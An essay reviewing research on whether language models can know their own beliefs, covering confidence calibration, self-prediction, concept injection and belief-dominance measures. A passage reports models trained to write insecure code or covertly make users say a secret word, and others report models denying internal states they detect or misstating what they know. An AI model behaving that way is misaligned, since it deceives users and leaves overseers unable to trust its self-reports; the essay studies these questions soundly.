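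Reasoning helps, up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.500 beforehand, no better than chance, and 0.791 afterwards. The gains on factual recall were modest, probably because recalling a fact doesn't produce working that the model can check, as a calculation does. But any competent reader could check the same working, so the improvement in mathematics doesn't require self-knowledge.

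Post-training can improve discrimination as well as distort calibration. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained small Qwen models that were often about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The training used only yes-or-no judgements about what the models knew, and it raised the AUROC of their underlying confidence scores to about 0.75.

### Good confidence from familiar names

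*Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) compares two explanations of how people judge their own knowledge. The direct-access view is that people sense the strength of a memory directly. The cue-utilization view, which Koriat favours, is that they infer from clues how likely they are to remember something, so their judgements are accurate only if those clues predict what they will remember.

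In a typical experiment, people study pairs of words and estimate how likely they are to recall the second word when shown the first. They can use features of the pair, such as whether the words are related. They can also use the conditions of study, such as how often they saw the pair, or their own experience, such as how easily the second word comes to mind. Koriat notes that one person's estimates moderately predict another person's recall, possibly because the same pairs are hard for everyone. That would be odd if people made their estimates only by reading their own memory.

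Koriat also describes an experiment in which a clue people used to judge their memory was misleading. People studied related pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them correctly eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, but they had been more confident about the related ones.

A language model could use clues in the same way. If asked for the capitals of Australia and Palau, it might report 99% confidence in its answer for Australia and 60% for Palau only because Australia is a much more familiar name. Models are generally more accurate about things that their training text mentions often, so these confidence levels would discriminate well between right and wrong answers even if the model never checked whether it had a belief about either capital.

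The type of question can be an equally useful clue. The volunteer in *ConfidenceBench* got 92% of the spatial puzzles right, 88% of the calculations, 56% of the book questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone with the same results who stated the average for each question's type as their confidence would score 0.157. They would achieve about half of the volunteer's improvement over stating the same confidence every time, without any insight into particular answers.

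Some clues to whether an answer is right depend on the state of the person answering. For example, nobody else can tell from the question how easily the answer came to that person's mind. So the important test is whether a model's confidence depends on anything that another reader couldn't get from the same text.

### Tests that can tell the difference

One way to test this is to compare a model's judgments with another model's. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen 2.5 72B to make the same kind of prediction. They did about equally well, at 77.6% and 78.2%. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen judged both its own answers and Llama's better than Llama did, probably because it had learned more of the right answers. We would expect this if the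 models were judging the questions and answers rather than themselves.

However, *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) points out that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. The three main models tested each had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A signal about whether one model knows the answer will therefore usually predict the other's success too. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes trained on a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better than probes trained on the other model's activations. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

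That is some evidence of privileged access, meaning that a system can learn about its own states more reliably than an outsider can. But the researchers found the signal using probes, and the models may not use it when they state their confidence.

Another approach is to keep question difficulty roughly constant. Fleming and Lau explain that variation in confidence and accuracy must then come from within the person answering. Researchers can also correct for difficulty statistically. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.876 on medical cases. Confidence was still about 5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones after adjustment for the strength and quality of the evidence in each case and for the format of the prompt. Statistical correction is weaker than holding difficulty constant, because a case can be hard in ways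 that the correction misses.

The most direct test changes the model's internal state without changing the text. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. They found a confidence signal in the activations at the line break after the answer, before the model had read any request for a rating. They then replaced those activations with ones from another question. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered high ratings, and activations from a high-confidence answer raised low ratings. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had no such directional effect.

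So Gemma's rating is at least partly grounded, since it changed with the internal state while the question and answer stayed the same. But the experiment doesn't show how Gemma produced that state. It could have computed a signal from the familiarity of the names, stored it at the line break and used it when the request came. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the signal is a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, because it explains differences in the ratings that the answer's token probabilities don't, but a measure of familiarity could also explain those differences.

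A version of the word-pair experiment might settle this. Researchers could invent 200 people and train a model on the birthplaces of half of them and the employers of the other half, mentioning every name equally often. They would then ask the model for each person's birthplace and employer. All the names would be equally familiar and both types of question equally common, so if the model were more confident about the facts it had learned, that confidence would have to depend on what it had stored.

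### From confidence to a belief about a belief

A trip planner that can tell when it doesn't know something also has to act on that. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. Four models answered 1,000 factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, by choosing from four options. The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

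Models abstained more often when their confidence had been low the first time. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the other factors the researchers considered, including the question's difficulty, its topic, and how easily a search could find relevant material. The researchers also altered Gemma's activations directly. Gemma abstained less often when they boosted its confidence and more often when they suppressed it.

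This is close to what McCarthy wanted, but it doesn't require a second-order belief. Suppose a model's degree of belief in its best answer is 0.4, and it abstains whenever that number is below 0.5. Its first-order belief and a threshold explain why it abstains, much as a thermostat's reading and setting explain why it turns on the heat. By McCarthy's criterion of economy, an observer shouldn't ascribe anything more to the model.

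This explanation fits less well with the finding that the models' stated confidence helped predict when they would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities the models gave to the answers. Stated confidence did this despite being worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model therefore seems to have more than one assessment of its answer, and to act on more than the assessment that produced the answer. Neuroscientists call this a second-order account of confidence. In a first-order account, confidence is just the strength of the signal behind the choice. A separate assessment lets a system notice a mistake after committing to an answer.

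*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) suggested that people generally form such an assessment, but language models may not unless prompted. The signal in Gemma is evidence against the suggestion about language models, because it appeared before any request for a rating.

But a model can make a separate assessment of an answer without having a belief about its own belief. In the Gemma experiment, the researchers pasted the model's earlier answer back into the prompt, which they explain gives exactly the same activations after the answer as if the model had just written it. By the same reasoning, Gemma would have given the same rating if a user had typed the same words in the same place. So Gemma can rate whether the answer is right without representing it as its own view. P(IK) is a better candidate because it is a prediction about a particular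 model, but the model could still predict success from the question alone.

Confidence about one's own confidence would be a clearer sign of a second-order belief, but no published study seems to test this directly. The test that *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls "second-order metacognition" measures ordinary confidence in an answer. The closest experiment may be in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), where a model chooses which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. One score is how often it chooses the question on which it had earlier stated more confidence. This tests whether its confidence is consistent, but the model can score well by assessing both questions again, without any view of how reliable its assessments are.

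Suppose a model gives a 50% probability both that a fair coin will land heads and that one obscure river is longer than another. It should predict that its coin estimate will stay the same whatever it reads, and that its river estimate will change once it looks up the lengths. Researchers could test this directly by asking a model to predict how far each of its estimates would move after a search, then running the search and scoring the predictions. They would need to use questions of a single type, because otherwise a model could score well by telling coin questions from river questions, without assessing its own estimates.

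## Does a model know itself better than an outsider could?

People usually know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, whereas everyone else has to watch them or ask. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to illustrate privileged access. If a language model has privileged access to its beliefs, we can learn things from its reports that would be harder to learn by studying it from outside. Otherwise, a second model that had studied the first could report on those beliefs just as well.

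### Two definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Gemini's guess about its sampling temperature meets this definition, but its claim to have read its elephant poem aloud does not. The definition matches theories on which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting behavior.

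The temperature experiment worked best when Gemini had to write a sentence about elephants before guessing whether its temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she says she has a fever, her report is accurate and the fever helped cause it, but she hasn't introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer.

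They propose that a system introspects when it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can make mistakes, as long as an outsider would make more. The definition limits the third party's computation because researchers with enough computing power can find out a great deal about any model. If a model could quickly report a state that researchers could detect only with a probe requiring much more computation, that would count as introspection.

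Song and colleagues repeated the temperature experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote a factual, crazy or ordinary sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*), at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting was. In a second experiment, the models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its sentence, and they did no better than guessing at either task.

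This is good evidence that the models were judging the text. It is weaker evidence about beliefs, because temperature is unusually hard for a network to detect. The software applies it to the network's output after the last layer, so the network can detect it only through its effects on the tokens that come back as input. A belief, by contrast, is part of what the layers compute, if the model has one.

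Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that someone who notices a pain can't be right that there is a pain but wrong about whose it is. Gemini could make that mistake about its temperature, because it relies on text that another model might have written. Comșa and Shanahan concede that any model could be given another model's conversation and continue it as if it had taken part from the start. Zakharova also argues that models have no lasting subject for the reports to be about, which would rule out introspection even if the reports were reliable. But someone who only wants to know what a model believes could still use a reliable report.

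### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by having two models predict the same model's answers. With Llama 3.1 70B as the model to predict and GPT-4o as the outsider, the experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers give Llama a prompt such as "Near the summits of Mount" and record its answer, say "Fuji".
2. In a separate conversation, they ask Llama what the second character of its answer to that prompt would be. The correct reply is "u", and Llama has to give it without any written reasoning.
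3. They train Llama on 30,000 questions of this kind, covering various prompts and properties of its answers.
4. They train GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's answers.
5. They test both on sets of prompts that neither saw in training.

GPT-4o has now seen as many examples of Llama's behaviour as Llama has. If Llama still predicts itself better, it is probably using information that isn't in the examples.

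| Whose answers | Predicting itself | Predicted by the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one of them being more capable. More examples wouldn't have helped the outsider much, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's answers levelled off after about 10,000.

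The models also learned more about themselves than the training covered, which was only each model's most likely answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict that the second character will be "a" 70% of the time. On a task like this, training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 for the outsider.

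Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself, but it also changed the model's answers to other prompts. GPT-4o's predictions of those answers matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The skill was narrow, though. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point. On questions about longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review it would write or the name of the main character in its story, the models did no better than if they had always given the most common answer. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints or doubts would sway it. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

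Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, though they didn't test this explanation directly. Llama might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers, as if it were completing the sentence, and use later layers to find the second letter. This would explain the failures with film reviews, because a model can't compute a whole review before producing its first token.

If the explanation is right, it is debatable whether Llama has privileged access. By Binder and colleagues' definition it does, because GPT-4o couldn't work out Llama's answers from examples. But Li's *Introspective Interpretability* (2024) gives the outsider equal resources and access to the model's inputs and outputs, specifically so that simulation won't count. Such an outsider can give Llama the prompt and look at the second letter of its answer, which Binder and colleagues agree would be the simpler way to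 find out. Song and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of privileged access, but their own definition seems to exclude it too, since running Llama on the prompt takes about as much computation as asking Llama to predict itself.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

An outsider may also do worse just because it is a different kind of model. A woman's identical twin could probably predict her better than a stranger could, even if neither twin ever introspected. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared models with very similar ones, including versions of the OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

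They used pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences themselves:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, they asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match its own direct preferences better than those of its near-twin.

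Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters, focusing on the 294 sentence pairs that divided the models. The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's replies tended to match the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but showed no extra match with its own. The result was the same when the models chose between two ways of continuing a text, including nonsense sentences and random strings of words that had no correct continuation.

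The models were good at grammar by both measures, so they had understood the questions. The mismatch shows that a model's judgments about good English are a poor guide to what it is likely to write. But it doesn't prove that models can't report their own probabilities when asked, because the questions were about English rather than about those probabilities. A model can know a rule that its own writing tends to break, just as people say "Who did you see?" while believing that "whom" is correct.

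*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports a more positive result, without training the models to predict themselves. In one task, a model had to predict the word at a particular position among the first ten words of its own reply. In another, it read a response it had written and picked which of five similar questions had produced it. On average, models did better on their own outputs than other models did. However, the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which models give different answers, and they didn't compare models with nearly identical ones, so the doubt about similarity remains.

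The outsider doesn't have to be a language model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers that saw only the input text did equally well. They also think introspection requires more than privileged access. The system must represent its own first-order representations, and a test has to rule out explanations that don't require this. Self-simulation is one such explanation, because a model can compute "Fuji" and find its second letter, "u", without representing "Fuji" as its own answer.

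### Describing traits learned in training

A model can also describe a habit it learned in training, even if it was never trained to describe itself. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025. They trained one model to choose gambles over smaller but certain rewards, another to write insecure code, and others to get a user to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated these experiments with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

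The researchers then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The gambling model described its habit correctly in every answer, and the coding model did so in 85% of answers. The models with a secret word were correct in 66% of answers when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

Adding a single fixed vector to the original model's activations was enough to produce these descriptions, with nearly the same effect as the training. The vectors for gambling and insecure code were almost unrelated, and neither had much effect on the other trait, so the models hadn't acquired a general ability to observe themselves. A vector that makes risk more attractive might simply make the model both choose gambles and say "risk". Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest instead that the coding model gave its descriptions because its original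 training text already linked insecure code with descriptions of such code.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* largely avoids the second problem by using random preferences. The researchers invented preferences for 100 pairings of a character with a kind of product. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a lot about how noisy a washing machine is and slightly prefer expensive ones. Each set of preferences consisted of five random weights between −100 and 100. The model saw only choices between two products, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighed each feature.

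After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model couldn't have improved its reports by using common sense, because the weights were random and nothing about Gregor Samsa implies them. Among the Qwen3 models, however, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report accurately under the standard training, and two smaller ones tended to report the reverse of how they chose.

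The researchers think the reports became accurate because the network began to store the preferences in earlier layers, where the parts that put information into words could use them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a 14-billion-parameter model's 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

They also looked for a sign of grounding that doesn't depend on reading the reports. They taught new characters to the step-1,000 and step-3,000 versions of the model by adding small sets of weights, then estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between these two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 for 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 for 32 with inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

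The researchers found support for this by switching on only the parts of the model that mattered most for one task and measuring how well it did the other. Models with inaccurate reports needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as models with accurate reports to recover the same share of the effect. But the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. The researchers suggest that when an accurate model has a low score, its report may not be grounded.

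These reports seem to be grounded, but they don't seem to give the model an advantage over an outsider. The researchers, as outsiders, worked out each model's preferences by applying standard statistics to 16 of its choices. However, the model couldn't see those choices when it made its reports, because each report came in a new conversation.

### Mistaken beliefs about version and ability

An outsider can easily do better than a model at answering questions about the model itself. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They could identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but didn't know their version or their place in the range. They also underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Haiku 5.5 each gave itself about the same score on the Epoch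 Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Variengien then let the models use the web and write code to test themselves. Their estimates barely changed, and mostly because the models worked out when their training data ended and concluded that they must be later models. Variengien suggests that the models' view of themselves comes more from text about earlier models than from anything they have done. These were quick experiments, and training a model to be modest could also lower its estimates. But modesty wouldn't explain why working out when their training data ended changed the estimates more than the chance to test themselves did.

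Models can be wrong about what they know. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Nie (2026) tested them on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right but claimed to know only 38%. It got 61% right among those it said it didn't know, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. This matters to people who test a model's forecasts on past events, because the test doesn't measure forecasting if the model already knows what happened.

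Telling the models to answer as of a past date removed most of their claims to know the outcome but left their accuracy unchanged. The models may only have been role-playing, but even so, their claims were an unreliable guide to what they knew. Nie concludes that testers should measure what a model knows instead of asking it.

### Answering by looking at the world

Evans's example of the third world war suggests that people usually find out what they believe by thinking about the world, not by looking inward. Philosophers call this the transparency account of self-knowledge, because people look through the belief to what it is about.

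This method can give privileged access without any inner sense. If Ana considers the evidence and concludes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, Byrne's rule lets her conclude that she believes it. She can't use the rule to find out what Ben believes, because considering the evidence only gives her own view. A language model that considers the question also reaches its own view, and another model might reach a different one. Under Li's definition, this still wouldn't be privileged access, because anyone who can run the model can ask it for the capital.

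Self-simulation is the same method with an extra step. Llama answers the hypothetical prompt and then finds the second letter of its answer. This would explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed changes in its behaviour, since the same network produces both.

The account also suggests how another result by Naphade and colleagues could arise without self-knowledge. They asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without written reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. Its predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemma did. When the researchers examined Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction made one layer spread its attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, GPT-5.2 may have predicted its choices better because it had considered the dilemma more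 carefully.

With the washing machines, the model may similarly have learned that Gregor Samsa hates noise, as a fact about Gregor, and used it both to choose for him and to report how it chose. The choices and reports would then have a common source, as the researchers found in the models with accurate reports.

A model can't use this method to find its temperature or version, because no question about the outside world has the same answer. It has to look for evidence about itself, as it would about any other system, and models did that badly in these experiments.

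Transparency has limits even for beliefs. A model that considers a question afresh reports its current view, which may differ from the one it had in an earlier conversation, as with Jamie the suspected werewolf. The method also doesn't show whether the model is remembering or guessing, so GPT-5 could correctly say what it believes an interest rate was and still be wrong about whether it knew the rate.

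A model's first-order beliefs could therefore cause it to report them accurately even if it had no second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about its beliefs. To show that it has second-order beliefs, researchers would need to ask about an internal state that it couldn't discover by thinking about the world or by reading its own text.

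## Can a model detect its own internal states?

In concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced in 2025, an experimenter adds the activation pattern for a concept such as dust to a model's internal activity and asks the model whether it notices anything. The model can't discover this added state by thinking about the world or rereading the conversation. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the technique to neurosurgery.

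A concept such as "dust" is not a belief, because on its own it can't be true or false. But a model that can detect one of its own states has at least part of what it needs to form beliefs about its own beliefs.

### How concept injection works

To find the pattern for dust, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations just before it replied. Lindsey then did the same with other words and subtracted the average, which removes whatever all such prompts have in common:

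dust vector = activations for "dust" − average activations for other words

If the activations were only three numbers long, with (5, 2, 1) for dust and an average of (4, 2, 3), the dust vector would be (1, 0, −2). An injection adds a multiple of this vector to the activations in one layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × dust vector

With a strength of 2, the software would add (2, 0, −4). Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

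In the prompt, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in some trials but not others. It is then asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model replies.

To pass, a reply has to be coherent, report an injected thought, and name the right concept. The report has to come before any mention of the concept, because an injection makes a model more likely to write about the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", then noticed the odd word and changed its answer.

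Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the concept at the best layer and strength. Opus 4 did about as well, and other Claude models did worse. None of the publicly released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected. When a model failed, it usually reported no injected thought. Very strong injections made the model write about the concept incoherently or produce garbled text.

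Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. One was that injections make a model say yes to anything, but they didn't increase the rate of yes answers to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Another was that a model claims to detect a thought only because this lets it talk about the injected concept. To test this, Lindsey used a prompt that invited the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

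The explanation in the prompt seems to help a lot. When Lindsey only asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but the model seemed to recognise the concept in just 2 of the 50 replies.

### Lindsey's four conditions

Accuracy and grounding are two of the four conditions that Lindsey sets for introspective awareness.

| Condition | What it requires | How the experiment tests it |
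|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is right | The model names the injected concept |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | The description changes with the injection |
| Internality | The state doesn't affect the description by way of the model's own text | The model reports the thought before mentioning the concept |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the fact about its own state before or while reporting it | Only indirectly, through the form of the question |

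The form of the question matters because the dust vector can make a model say "dust" without recognising anything, but it doesn't make the model more likely to say "yes" in general. If the model says yes when asked whether it notices an injected thought, some further step must link the vector to that answer. Lindsey takes this step as evidence that the model recognises something about its state, though perhaps only that the state is unusual.

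Most of the later research is about what that step consists of.

### Injections that a model denies

A model that reports detecting nothing may still carry a trace of the injection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues looked for such traces in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed a prewritten opening exchange, then stopped injecting it before asking the model about it. The injection couldn't have changed the words of that exchange, so any trace had to be in the activations the model stores for earlier tokens.

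When asked whether it had detected an injected thought, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a network can use its earlier activations and quoted a summary of Lindsey's findings. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one, so the document hadn't just made the model more likely to say "yes" regardless of whether there was an injection.

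The researchers also converted the activations after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise at about layer 48 of 64, came close to 100% around layer 60, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. A model can therefore answer "no" even though "yes" was far more probable a few layers earlier.

It is less clear that the document worked by teaching the model how to look at its own states, because a prompt that falsely said the researchers had retrained the model did about as well. The best of the 24 prompts combined meaningless filler text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". It produced a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

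Some of the shift towards "yes" may also come from uncertainty. Injections barely affected responses to questions with obvious answers, but they shifted responses to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. With several of the prompts, responses to the confusing questions shifted more than responses to the question about injected thoughts.

According to the summary by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Uzay Macar and colleagues (2026) traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to a circuit with two kinds of features, which are patterns in the activations that researchers can single out. "Gate" features in later layers produce a default answer of no. "Evidence carrier" features in earlier layers can suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer yes.

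When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. This suggests that training a model to refuse requests can also make it deny states that it is able to detect. But post-training also seems to create the ability, because Macar and colleagues didn't find it in base models. Lindsey also found that no base model had a pass rate higher than its false-alarm rate.

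The circuit is good evidence that Gemma's reports are grounded, because it connects the injected state to the answer. But this connection alone doesn't show that Gemma has beliefs about the state or about itself, since a smoke alarm also connects smoke to sound without having any beliefs about the smoke or itself.

### Noticing something without knowing what

If the circuit works like an alarm, a model may be able to detect something unusual without being able to identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found this pattern in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The study repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts and scored detection and identification separately.

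In the layers where detection worked best, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of replies at any layer. Neither gave a false alarm in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), but so few trials could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of a few percent.

The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Even when "apple" is excluded, Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. A model that could partly identify the concept should have made related mistakes, such as guessing "sea" for "ocean".

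Lederman and Mahowald think that the models detect an anomaly and then have to find something to call it. When they name the right concept, it is because the injection is still pushing them to talk about it. Three further experiments support this:

- The researchers made the model appear to have said the concept's name, such as "Bread", before the question. In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by at most 11.4.
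- When they stopped the injection before the model began its reply, it identified the concept much less often.
- Correct names came later in a reply than wrong ones, as if the injection took time to win out over a default such as "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald's account resembles an influential theory of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. In Lederman and Mahowald's version, the sense that something has happened is genuine, but the explanation of what happened comes afterwards. If a model had this kind of access to its beliefs, it might notice that one of them had changed without being able to tell which.

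Even the detection rates should be discounted somewhat. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where this happened less. Even there, with a strong injection, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. It also said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts than to any of these other questions, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect. *Introspection or entropy?*, an independent test that also compares injected models' answers on unrelated questions, argues that current open models don't meet the conditions for introspection at all.

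The smaller Qwen model's results seem to conflict with this picture. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a list of nine concepts, asked which one they had injected, and read its answer from a late layer. With the best prompt, it correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but it never picked "cats" or "bread". Overall, its answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, roughly enough to narrow nine options to three. Their separate post, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, says that the model struggles to identify the concept without support.

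Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the concept was still present in the activations, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree. If "death" is still active when the model reads a list that includes "death", that item will stand out whether or not the model recognises the concept as injected. The model was best at identifying the concept with a prompt on which it detected injection no better than chance.

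### How strongly a model represents Paris

In these experiments, the model has to detect a foreign concept. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to belief, which asks a model about two answers that compete inside it. The researchers gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. While the models reasoned in writing before answering, the researchers measured how strongly "Paris" and "New York" were present in the activations.

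To read one set of activations, they inserted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present. They repeated this for every token of the reply and every layer, and called the result Belief Dominance:

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g| × L)) × Σᵢ Σₗ ψ(hᵢₗ, b)

Here g is the reply, |g| is its number of tokens, L is the number of layers and b is the candidate answer. The activation at token i and layer l is hᵢₗ, and ψ is 1 if the text decoded from it contains the answer and 0 otherwise. Belief Dominance is therefore the share of all activations whose decoded text contains the answer.

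For example, a reply of 50 tokens from a model with 80 layers gives 4,000 sets of activations. If 1,600 of them produce text about Paris and 1,000 produce text about New York, the scores are 0.40 for Paris and 0.25 for New York, a difference of 0.15.

The researchers varied the prompt to see how this difference changed. The table gives the median difference for factual questions. Positive numbers favour the true answer.

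| What the prompt adds | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

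Just mentioning New York had a small effect, and claiming that it was the capital had a much larger one. Both models also gave more weight to the encyclopaedia than to Reddit, as anything that holds beliefs should.

Belief Dominance also predicted a model's final answer. To test whether the representations caused the answers, the researchers slightly amplified one representation, and the model then gave the matching answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. This goes some way towards meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model use a representation for it to count as a belief.

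But the measure doesn't distinguish believing a claim from going along with it. Gemma's score was about zero when it was told to trust its own knowledge and −0.49 when it was told to treat the user as authoritative, even though the second instruction is no evidence about France. That change is closer to what Friedman and Duede call acceptance. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues acknowledge this, defining a belief as whatever representation guides the model's response, which isn't necessarily what the model holds to be true. The measure also detects only the concept of Paris, not the claim that Paris is the capital, although a model that writes about a city while deciding between two capitals is probably considering it as an answer.

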